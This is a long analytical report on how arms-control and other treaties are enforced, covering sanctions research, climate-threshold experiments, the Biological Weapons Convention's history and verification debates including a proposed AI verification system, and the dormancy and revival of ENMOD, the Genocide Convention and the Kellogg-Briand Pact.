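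The conclusion about new treaties goes further than the evidence allows. States choose whether to accept sanctions, and those that already intend to comply have the least to fear from them. A treaty with penalties may therefore look effective because of which states joined it. Von Stein raised this selection problem. Penalties could also look less effective than they are, if states add them mainly to treaties on the hardest problems.

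The team's method of combining studies also makes it hard to tell how much a treaty changed. The team converted very different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour, into Z-statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from random variation. A study with more data can produce a higher Z-statistic for an effect of the same size. Poirier and Hoffman say that the evidence needs to improve and that researchers may have studied some treaties too little to show a benefit. If a treaty stopped a germ weapons programme before it began, there would be almost no data from which to measure that effect.

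The definition of enforcement matters for treaties without inspectors, since they often rely mainly on public criticism. The team's earlier protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" among the forms of enforcement to examine. The later finding concerns formal sanctions, so it does not settle whether naming and shaming works.

Effects were largest in studies that measured them from signing. Studies that measured from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from the treaty's entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation may change behaviour by bringing officials together and creating expectations. It is also possible that governments change their policies before they sign, in which case signing would not be the cause.

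### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

Fear of the catastrophe itself might make up for weak enforcement. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players. To prevent a shared loss, each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each player also had €20 that could not be spent on chips. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few, each member lost about €15.

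In the basic version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. If each player bought a fair share of 15, at a cost of €6, everyone ended with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each ended with €16. If the others had bought their 15, a player who bought one fewer saved €1 but triggered the €15 loss. No court or inspector had to punish the free rider. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that "nature herself enforces an agreement" of this kind.

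Other groups knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Including the usual €0.05, an expensive chip cost €1 and returned €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. The group would do best by buying all 200 chips, but each player had a reason to leave the expensive ones to someone else.

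Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, though neither was binding. Some groups also faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

| What was uncertain | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Players cooperated no less when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure of the threshold that would trigger it. In 16 of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, the players bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four groups faced a risk of at least 80 per cent, and all of them lost when a spinning wheel picked the threshold. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but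 when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent bought fewer than they had pledged.

The uncertainty has to become very small before cooperation recovers. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges than the original. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), reports that no group in that follow-up avoided catastrophe when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, while 40 per cent did when it lay between 145 and 155. Hurlstone, White and Newell also ran their own ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. A precise warning increased cooperation and lowered the risk of catastrophe, though not reliably, and a vaguer warning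 did not help.

Students playing for a few euros may behave differently from governments, and the 2012 players met only once, so they could not build trust or punish anyone later. Parties to a weapons treaty also face a harder task than the players did. The players' contributions were added together, so a generous member could make up for a stingy one. With germ weapons, one state's secret laboratory could cause the disaster however carefully every other party had behaved.

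## The Biological Weapons Convention: the record and the attempts to add verification

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in April 1972. With the United States and Britain, it became one of the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and the list of members. Over the next two years, Soviet leaders began to expand their germ weapons programme, which grew into the largest known to historians.

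### The Soviet programme and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government set up in 1973–74 and presented as part of the civilian drug industry. Biopreparat made vaccines and medicines, but it also developed germ weapons for the army, which had its own laboratories. Its scientists used new genetic engineering methods to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The civilian cover let the programme buy equipment and recruit scientists openly.

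The size of the Soviet programme is uncertain because many of the figures come from people who left it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until 1992, put its staff at more than 30,000. Estimates for the whole programme, including military and agricultural laboratories, reach about 60,000. Many of these people worked on ordinary medicines or did not know what their research was for. Alibek also said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year. That figure was a plan for wartime production, and outsiders do not know how much anthrax the Soviet Union stored.

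In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. They lived or worked near Compound 19, a military laboratory. The authorities blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB removed hospital records. In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation and got the same story. Soviet doctors repeated it on a visit to the United States in 1988, and some American scientists, including Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

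Meselson later helped to disprove it. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples from the autopsies, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Meselson's team went to the city, interviewed families and worked out where the victims had been on Monday 2 April 1979. The team reported in the journal *Science* in 1994 that most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from Compound 19. Livestock had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

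The team identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. Soviet doctors had counted 64 deaths, while Alibek heard figures above 100. The exact total cannot be established because of the missing records. The team estimated that the laboratory may have released less than a gram of spores.

### Yeltsin's admission and the visits that broke down

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that the organisation was developing biological weapons. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, instead of using the treaty's complaint procedures. They probably avoided a public accusation because they needed his help on German reunification and other arms agreements.

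In January 1991 a joint British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts delayed them and kept some areas closed, but the visitors saw large fermenters and chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. At the Vector institute in Siberia, an employee mentioned work on smallpox. The World Health Organization had approved only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, to keep that virus.

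Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, became president of Russia in 1991. In 1992 he admitted that the germ weapons programme had continued, banned it by decree, and told a newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. In its report to the other parties that year, Russia dated the offensive programme from 1946 to March 1992, which meant it had continued for 17 years after the treaty entered into force. Russian officials later retreated from much of this.

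Few people in Washington or London trusted the army to obey the decree. In September 1992 the three governments agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites would follow once they had settled the rules. Western teams went to Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At Pokrov, east of Moscow, they found protected bunkers and equipment for growing viruses in very large numbers of eggs.

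Russian teams then visited American and British sites, including a Pfizer plant in Indiana on the site of a wartime germ weapons factory, and said they were suspicious too. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the visits, described in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) how the process stalled over access to military sites. It had collapsed by about 1996. Russia has never opened its main military biological institutes to Western inspectors.

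### Whether inspectors would have caught it

The visits of the early 1990s suggest that inspectors could have recognised the programme once they were inside its buildings. Some of the plants were far larger than any medical use required, and there was a chamber for setting off small explosives, which vaccine makers have little need for. Compulsory declarations would also have forced Moscow either to declare the sites, which inspectors could then visit, or to break the rules by leaving them out. The discovery of a large undeclared plant would then have been enough to establish a breach, whatever the plant's purpose.

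But the 1991 visitors knew where to go because Pasechnik had told them. Without him, they might have spent years visiting real vaccine factories. The Soviet government also had a cover story for each site and time to remove evidence before a routine visit. It had long refused in arms control talks to allow inspectors on its territory. If the 1972 treaty had required inspections, the Soviet Union would very probably not have signed.

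Iraq is a better test because its government could not refuse inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its banned weapons and sent inspectors who could enter any site without warning. Iraq had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, under the ceasefire terms, so it was not a full party when it made its biological weapons.

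Even with these powers, the inspectors needed four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons program. They visited Al Hakam, its main production plant, in 1991 but could not disprove Iraq's claim that the plant made animal feed. They eventually learned from trade records that foreign suppliers had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient on which bacteria multiply, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it admitted filling weapons only after Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan the next month.

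The inspectors destroyed Al Hakam in 1996, and the American team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no later production. But Iraq had secretly destroyed its filled weapons in 1991 and kept poor records, so the inspectors could not confirm that none were left. That doubt later served as an argument for war.

| Inspections | Access | What guided the inspectors | What they found | What they could not settle |
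|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, January 1991 | Four sites, with some areas closed | A defector | Oversized fermenters, aerosol test chambers | What the army's laboratories did |
| Russia, 1993–94 | Non-military sites | Two defectors and the earlier visits | Large reserve capacity for production | Whether the military programme had ended |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Any site, by order of the Security Council | Suppliers' records, then documents that Iraq handed over | Production, and later the filled weapons Iraq had made | Whether Iraq had destroyed everything |

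Routine visits to declared sites alone would probably not have exposed the Soviet programme. A right to investigate suspicious outbreaks might have done so as early as 1979. Meselson's team needed hospital evidence, interviews and a weather record, all of which would have been easier to get in the month of the outbreak than 13 years later. Investigators could have shown that the victims were downwind of Compound 19 without entering it.

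### Why germ weapons stayed rare

In 1989 CIA director William Webster said that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons. Many people expected the number to grow as the technology became cheaper, but today the United States accuses only two countries of running an offensive programme. CBW Events calls this the treaty's underlying success and credits the treaty with a major part in it, but does not separate the treaty's effect from other causes.

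The main rival explanation is that the weapons are of little use to armies. In a 2025 article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus argue that states have struggled to find effective military uses for germ weapons and that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead to new programmes. Britain and the United States both gave up their offensive programmes before there was a treaty, Britain in the 1950s, which partly supports this argument. Iraq used poison gas heavily against Iran but is not known to have used germ weapons in battle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 but killed nobody because it used a harmless vaccine strain.

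The low usefulness of biological weapons cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union spent heavily on them for two decades although it already had nuclear weapons. American tests over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread germs over large areas. Some of President Nixon's advisers worried that poorer countries would copy a cheap and powerful weapon.

The treaty also makes germ weapons less useful, because an army that has to hide them cannot easily train troops to use them, test them in the open or threaten an enemy with them. Cross and Carus themselves mention that any association with such weapons is politically damaging, and much of that damage probably comes from the ban. The treaty probably mattered most for states with only a mild interest in germ weapons, which may well have decided that the weapons were not worth the secrecy. It added little where governments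 had already lost interest, and it did not stop the Soviet Union or South Africa.

### The latest accusations and the replies

The US State Department (2025) says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes that violate the treaty. It says only that China's and Iran's activities raise concerns about compliance. It adds that nobody has verified that China dismantled a programme it allegedly ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. The Washington Times (2025) reports that American intelligence agencies suspect China of using research on seafood poisoning as cover for weapons work on marine toxins, which attack the nervous system and can kill in tiny amounts.

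All four governments deny the charges. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* records China's statement that it complies and has never had an active germ weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the country has consistently supported the complete prohibition and destruction of all weapons of mass destruction.

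Outsiders have little evidence to judge between them. The United States has published only part of its evidence and has never asked for a formal consultation about any of the four. In 2024 the Washington Post published satellite images showing large new buildings at Sergiev Posad, one of the Russian military institutes that stayed closed to outsiders in the 1990s. Russia says the institute works on defence against disease, and the images cannot disprove this.

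American accusations have also become less consistent. In June 2026 the office of the Director of National Intelligence, then Tulsi Gabbard, released allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. The United States had rejected similar allegations at the Security Council in 2022. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, noted that the release's last two slides came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing. Ukraine's foreign and health ministries denied the allegations and said the country complies with the treaty.

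### The verification protocol of 1991–2001

The Gulf War and the Soviet revelations persuaded many governments that the treaty needed some form of verification. In 1991 the parties set up an expert group, VEREX, to study which verification measures were technically possible. It assessed 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to sampling inside plants, and reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could help. In 1995 the parties began to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would bind the states that joined it.

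By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete text of about 210 pages. It set out how a permanent organisation would run the planned declarations, visits and investigations:

- Each state would declare its biological defence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites every year.
- Inspectors would visit some declared sites, chosen at random, and could make further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration.
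- Any party could ask for a short-notice investigation of a suspected attack, a suspicious outbreak or a suspect facility. An executive council of member states would have a say in whether it went ahead.

As under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host government could limit what inspectors saw in order to protect secrets.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft protocol and the approach behind it. He said that it would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country determined to cheat, and would put defence secrets and confidential business information at risk. The American government also feared that it would weaken export controls on dangerous materials.

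The United States called the protocol both too weak and too intrusive. These complaints are compatible, because a cheat could leave its secret laboratory off its declaration while honest states opened their real ones, but critics treated them as a contradiction. A better reply was that the protocol would have been useful even if it missed some cheats. It would have made a large programme harder to hide, and short-notice investigations could have followed up a defector's report or an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk.

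In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American projects that helped explain the refusal. The Pentagon had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment, partly to learn whether anyone would notice, and had made harmless bacteria in it. This supported the American argument that inspectors would miss a small plant. The CIA had also built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. It considered this work defensive, but some officials doubted that the treaty allowed it. Declarations and visits might have forced the United States to explain these projects to other governments.

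Several other states, including China, Iran and Russia, objected to parts of the text, so it might have failed even with American support. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal was enough to end the talks. In December 2001 the United States proposed disbanding the negotiating group, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

The Obama administration did not revive the protocol after taking office. *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) reported that the administration's strategy, announced in December 2009, left the protocol aside. In her speech to the parties, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation and Bioterrorism* (2009), Tauscher, the responsible under secretary of state, argued that a binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification.

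### The American proposal to use AI

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), he spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the proposal, and his government published no document explaining it.

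*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thinks the parties should treat the speech as a rare sign of American interest and use it to win support for more modest measures. He sees no chance that AI alone could fill the gap in verification.

The details that followed were mostly about things other than verification. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer for an American event at the parties' meeting in Geneva, advertised a discussion of how AI could help with verification and enforcement. At the event, on 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to fill in the yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks, without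 mentioning AI, and the speakers avoided a question about how to show that such a system works. The United States had submitted no working paper to the negotiators.

UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes some of the more specific ideas researchers have proposed. In one project, researchers at two universities in Hamburg are training software to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial plant. If the company secretly switched to a strain that makes a harmful agent, the readings should change. The software is meant to flag the change without revealing how the company makes its product, which would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy.

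VERTIC, a verification research group in London, and King's College London tried a method from nuclear inspection. They mapped the steps a state might take to make a biological weapon, listed the traces each step would leave, and examined which monitoring measures would detect them. The treaty's existing yearly reports did not cover some of these traces. This work is useful even if computers are never used to search for the traces.

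Neither project removes the need for access. The Hamburg software needs readings from inside a plant, so a state would have to let someone install the equipment and trust whoever reads the results. It would not find an undeclared laboratory. AI could help analysts search trade data and scientific papers from outside, but Iraq's missing growth medium shows that somebody still has to visit the country and ask where it went.

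### The working group and its last session

The parties returned to verification in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and gave it 60 working days over four years. The conference hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but the group missed that date, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that would have considered the group's report.

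The draft report would create two mechanisms. One would give the parties scientific advice through a large group open to all of them and a smaller committee of up to 25 experts. The other would use a fund of voluntary contributions to help poorer countries with peaceful biology and with carrying out the treaty. Diplomats have kept the two texts parallel because many developing countries want assistance to receive as much weight as security.

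The draft promises only more talks on verification. Under it, the next review conference, in 2027, would set up another group, open to all parties, to discuss compliance and verification measures. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegations clearly agreed in February on creating this group but not on its task. The chairman's text referred to "possible legally-binding measures", a phrase that the parties had accepted in 2022. Some delegations insist that a verification system can work only if every measure is legally binding. Others would combine a binding core with voluntary measures. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding".

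| Dispute | Main positions | After the August 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force of verification | All measures binding, or a mixture | Not settled |
| What to verify | The United States proposed only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction; others want more articles included | Nearly all the text provisionally agreed, using language from Article I |
| Sanctions and export refusals | Some importing countries want to challenge refusals; exporters want to keep control | Partly agreed |
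| Who may pay into the assistance fund | The United States opposed money from bodies that are not parties, such as the European Union; the other speakers favoured it | Not settled |
| Consensus and the powers of the annual meeting | Some want every decision left to the review conference, held about every five years; others want faster decisions | Set aside by the chairman |

Until this year Iran and Russia were the main objectors. A week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely, including on this treaty. Russia wants to keep help after a biological attack separate from ordinary scientific cooperation. In February it called the discussion a "first reading" of the text, a description that the chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, firmly rejected. The United States has since raised many objections. It was the only delegation to oppose a compromise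 on fair geographical and gender representation among the experts, and it wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China has promoted.

The August session began badly, with delegations refusing to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer sent them home early on the first day to consider whether they wanted "to be serious". Progress improved after he divided the disputes among small groups. CBW Events reports that by the end of the week the parties had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. That figure somewhat overstates the progress, because the remaining text includes some of the hardest questions and no party has to honour its agreement to any paragraph unless all of them accept the whole report.

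The working group holds its final session in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, and the annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December. If the parties agree on measures, they still have to adopt them at the review conference in 2027. Meyer has warned that some measures might otherwise have to wait until the following review conference, in 2032.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic but that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun privately discussing working through another forum. One option is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which states could use as a basis for investigations and scientific advice without first settling the arguments over trade and assistance.

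## How treaties fall dormant and how they are revived

If diplomats fall back on the Geneva Protocol to investigate germ weapons, they will be reviving a treaty that governments have ignored for long stretches since 1925. Its age and neglect have almost no legal effect, because a treaty normally remains fully binding on its parties even if nobody has used it for decades.

### Why disuse does not end a treaty

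Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can end or leave a treaty only on the treaty's own terms or on grounds listed in the convention. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts at least thirteen articles with such default rules. The convention does not formally apply to treaties concluded before it took effect in 1980, but courts treat most of these rules as customary law. The table applies the main rules to ENMOD, which has unlimited duration and no withdrawal clause.

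| Article | Rule | Applied to ENMOD |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | A treaty ends under its own terms, or if all parties consent after consulting the other contracting states | All 78 parties would have to agree |
| 55 | Losing members does not end a treaty, even below the number it needed to enter into force, unless it provides otherwise | ENMOD would survive mass withdrawal |
| 56 | If there is no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it, with 12 months' notice | Doubtful |
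| 59 | A later treaty between all the same parties replaces the earlier one, if they intended this or the two are incompatible | No such treaty exists |
| 60 | Other parties may respond to a material breach by suspending or ending the treaty | No party has formally alleged a breach |
| 61 | A party may leave if something indispensable for carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared | Nothing has |
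| 62 | A party may leave after an unforeseen change that removes an essential basis of its consent and radically transforms its duties | Technology has changed, but the preamble expected that |

Long disuse is not on the list of grounds for ending a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains that the drafters considered adding it but decided a separate rule was unnecessary, because the draft already let all the parties end a treaty at any time by consent. In the Commission's view, disuse may be the reason a treaty ends in practice, but the legal basis is the parties' consent to abandon it, which a court can infer from their conduct.

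Most writers accept the Commission's theory of a silent agreement, but lawyers still disagree about it. Kolb (2007), in *La désuétude en droit international public*, reports the objection that the final text of Article 54 requires consultation before the parties end a treaty by consent, which fits badly with consent that no government ever expresses. Some writers instead think that disuse can create a new customary rule that cancels the old treaty, if states stop applying it and come to believe that it no longer binds them. Kolb prefers this customary theory because abandonment is usually gradual and seldom the result of a decision. He also thinks the choice makes little practical difference, since a judge would examine the same conduct under either theory and ask what the other parties could reasonably have understood by it.

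Kolb found only one court that had clearly held that a treaty had ended through disuse and explained why. In 1973 Austria's Constitutional Court had to decide whether a 1930 economic treaty with Germany still gave Germans the right to buy land in Austria. After the Second World War, Austria had given the Allies a list of its agreements in force that omitted the treaty. Local officials had ignored the treaty. Germany had never protested, and had left the treaty out of its own periodic list of treaties and a European review of trade agreements. The court concluded from this that both governments had given up the treaty.

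Other courts have been much more reluctant. In 1971 the European Communities' court held that the European Commission had not lost certain powers over nuclear materials just because it had not used them. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly avoided ruling on whether the General Act of 1928, a League of Nations treaty on settling disputes, had lapsed. France argued that it had in a 1970s case about nuclear tests, and Turkey later argued the same in a dispute over the Aegean seabed. Kolb thinks the argument was wrong, because states had continued to invoke the Act.

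A right may go unused because no occasion for it arises. It can also have an effect without being exercised, as when the threat of a veto persuades governments to change a draft resolution. A state complies with a prohibition by not acting, so if no party to ENMOD has used the weather as a weapon since 1978, the lack of cases is what full compliance would produce. A state that wanted to prove that ENMOD had lapsed would have to show that parties had openly broken it and that the others had accepted this.

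Some governments evidently think that ENMOD still binds them. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken list nine states that have joined it in the last 20 years, including China. Canada, Denmark and Norway mention it in recent military manuals, and Australia's armed forces check new weapons against it.

### How ENMOD became dormant

The CIA began the American rainmaking programme in South-East Asia in 1963, according to Vöneky, and the US Air Force took part from 1967 to 1972. Officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration disagreed about whether it was legal. The journalist Seymour Hersh described the programme in the New York Times in July 1972. A year later the Senate called for a treaty banning any environmental modification as a weapon of war, and any research directed at it.

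The treaty that the superpowers negotiated is much narrower. It has no express ban on research, and it covers only techniques whose effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". An agreed understanding from the negotiations defines each word:

- "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season.
- "Severe" means significant harm or disruption to people's lives, natural resources, the economy or other assets.

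Effects need to meet only one of ENMOD's three criteria, whereas Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which also dates from 1977, protects the environment in war only from damage that meets all three of its own: widespread, long-term and severe. ENMOD's threshold is therefore lower than its wording may suggest, and a rainmaking campaign across parts of Vietnam and Laos would probably have been widespread enough if it worked. Some governments tried to remove the threshold, or at least clarify it, during the negotiations and at later conferences, but according to UNODA they never reached consensus. Turkey signed the treaty but complained that the three terms were unclear, and it has not ratified it.

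ENMOD entered into force on 5 October 1978. Article VIII required the UN Secretary-General to convene one conference after five years, and 35 parties attended it in Geneva in September 1984. No later conference was compulsory, but a majority of the parties could request one at least five years after the last. If ten years passed without a conference, the Secretary-General had to ask the parties whether they wanted one, and had to convene it if ten of them, or a third if that was fewer, said yes.

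The parties met again in September 1992 and have not met since. In their final document, they asked for an inquiry if no conference took place before 2002. In March 2013 the Secretary-General asked all the parties for their views on holding a third conference, and in January 2014 he told them that fewer than ten had replied in favour. Raczek (2022), in *Geoengineering*, reads Article VIII as requiring such an inquiry every ten years and expected the next inquiry by 2023.

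Under these rules, ignoring the Secretary-General's letter has the same effect as voting against a meeting. Regular conferences give a foreign ministry a reason to keep an official who knows the treaty, prepare positions and read other states' papers. The 2013 letter came after 20 years without a meeting, and it probably reached many ministries where nobody had worked on ENMOD. The lack of meetings also left nobody to update the treaty's definitions or persuade more states to join, which gave governments even less reason to meet.

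The missing schedule only partly explains why ENMOD's parties stopped meeting. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires just one review conference, but its parties used each conference to arrange the next. They had Sverdlovsk, the Soviet programme and verification to argue about, while ENMOD's parties had no accusation or known weapon to discuss. Vöneky adds that terrorism, cyber-attacks and drones may have seemed more urgent after the Cold War. The meetings probably stopped because the parties lacked interest, and the rules then made it hard to restart them.

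### The argument over reviving ENMOD

Advocates of reviving the treaty argue that the technology it anticipated is now being developed and used. Raczek cites World Meteorological Organization figures showing that more than 50 countries carry out weather modification or related operations. China planned to be able to modify the weather over half its territory by 2025, which alarmed India. Iran has accused Israel of stealing its rain by seeding clouds. Scientists are also studying solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If one state could do this alone, it could change rainfall in many others.

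Vöneky extends the argument to biotechnology. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population much faster than by normal inheritance. Releasing one to destroy another country's crops could fall under both ENMOD and the Biological Weapons Convention. ENMOD can also cover simple methods. In 1992 its parties agreed that using herbicides can breach the treaty if it upsets a region's ecological balance and causes damage that meets the treaty's threshold.

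Environmental damage has also become easier to measure. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken note that UN agencies and private groups now document it during wars. In 2024, the UN Environment Assembly asked for technical guidance on collecting such data. Satellites can show whether a change covers several hundred square kilometres or lasts a season, which few outsiders could have established in 1977.

ENMOD is also attractive because other forums have made little progress on geoengineering. A resolution on governing it failed at the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, and the subject was still divisive there in December 2025. ENMOD already binds the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom, which are all the permanent members of the Security Council except France. In October 2024, at an international Red Cross conference, Nigeria and the European Union's member states pledged to consider joining.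 Most EU members are already parties, so the pledge matters mainly for Nigeria and the few EU members outside the treaty, above all France.

The main objection is that Article III of ENMOD protects peaceful uses and encourages states to share the technology. If a government sprays particles to slow global warming and causes a drought in a neighbouring country, it has probably not broken the treaty, because its purpose was peaceful. Raczek recognises the problem and wants the parties to agree on what "peaceful" and "hostile" mean.

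Vöneky argues that a state cannot escape the ban just by claiming a peaceful purpose. If no peaceful explanation is plausible, she would treat the use as hostile unless the state proves otherwise. Under this test, seeding clouds over an enemy's supply roads would count as hostile. Geoengineering seldom would, because slowing global warming is nearly always a plausible reason for it. A country that suffers a resulting drought might have a stronger claim under the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm, which also applies to peaceful activities.

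ENMOD's scope is narrow in other ways. It protects only other parties, so it doesn't cover damage to the high seas, outer space or a state's own territory. Iran has signed but not ratified the treaty, so it could not bring its complaint about stolen rain under it. Vöneky reports that most scholars think the treaty does not cover setting fire to oil wells, because the attacker destroys something people built and does not manipulate a natural process.

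There is a good case for reviving ENMOD as a ban on deliberate attacks, since more members would extend the ban and a conference could clarify it at little cost. The case is weak for climate policy, because controlling peaceful geoengineering would require a substantially different treaty.

### Three treaties that returned to use

#### The Genocide Convention

For four decades after the Genocide Convention took effect in 1951, states brought only one case under it to the International Court of Justice, and that case ended without a ruling. The table lists the cases in which states have relied on the convention since then.

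| Filed | Case | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1973 | Pakistan v. India | Plan to hand over 195 prisoners for trial in Bangladesh | Withdrawn in December 1973 |
| March 1993 | Bosnia v. Yugoslavia (later Serbia) | War in Bosnia | Breach of the duties to prevent and punish, 2007 |
| April 1999 | Yugoslavia v. ten NATO states | Bombing over Kosovo | Two cases removed in 1999, eight dismissed in 2004 |
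| July 1999 | Croatia v. Yugoslavia (later Serbia) | War in Croatia | Both sides' genocide claims rejected, 2015 |
| May 2002 | Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Rwanda | War in eastern Congo | Dismissed, 2006 |
| November 2019 | The Gambia v. Myanmar | The Rohingya | Genocide found, 2026 |
| February 2022 | Ukraine v. Russia | Russia's claim of genocide in eastern Ukraine | Pending in part |
| December 2023 | South Africa v. Israel | War in Gaza | Pending |
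| March 2024 | Nicaragua v. Germany | Support for Israel | Pending |
| March 2025 | Sudan v. United Arab Emirates | Darfur | Removed in May 2025 |

The Genocide Convention was revived without any change to its text. Bosnia could sue in 1993 without any other government's approval because Article IX already gave the International Court of Justice jurisdiction. The court issued its first order 19 days later. Political change also extended the court's reach. The Soviet Union had rejected Article IX when it joined the convention but withdrew that reservation in 1989, which is why Ukraine could sue Russia in 2022.

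Each case has also made the next one easier to bring. In Bosnia v. Serbia, the International Court of Justice set out a test for the duty to prevent, and in The Gambia v. Myanmar it allowed a state that had not been injured itself to sue. The convention's use in criminal trials revived over the same period. In 1998 the UN tribunal for Rwanda convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a former mayor, in the first genocide judgment by an international court.

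#### The Kellogg-Briand Pact

The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 has two short substantive articles. In them, the parties condemned war as a means of settling disputes, renounced it "as an instrument of national policy", and promised to use only peaceful means. The pact had no inspectors, court or penalties, and did not require states to punish anyone. More than 60 states eventually joined, including Germany, Italy and Japan.

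The Kellogg-Briand Pact failed almost at once. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and did not withdraw when the United States announced in 1932 that it would not recognise gains made in violation of the pact. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany attacked Poland in 1939.

After the Second World War, the four main Allied powers set up a tribunal at Nuremberg to try German leaders, partly for "crimes against peace". The defence objected that the pact had never made war a crime for individuals. The judges answered that a war that broke the pact was illegal and that those who planned and waged it committed a crime. They compared the pact with the 1907 Hague rules on warfare, which also named no penalties, although courts had long punished soldiers for breaking them. The tribunal convicted 12 defendants of waging aggressive war.

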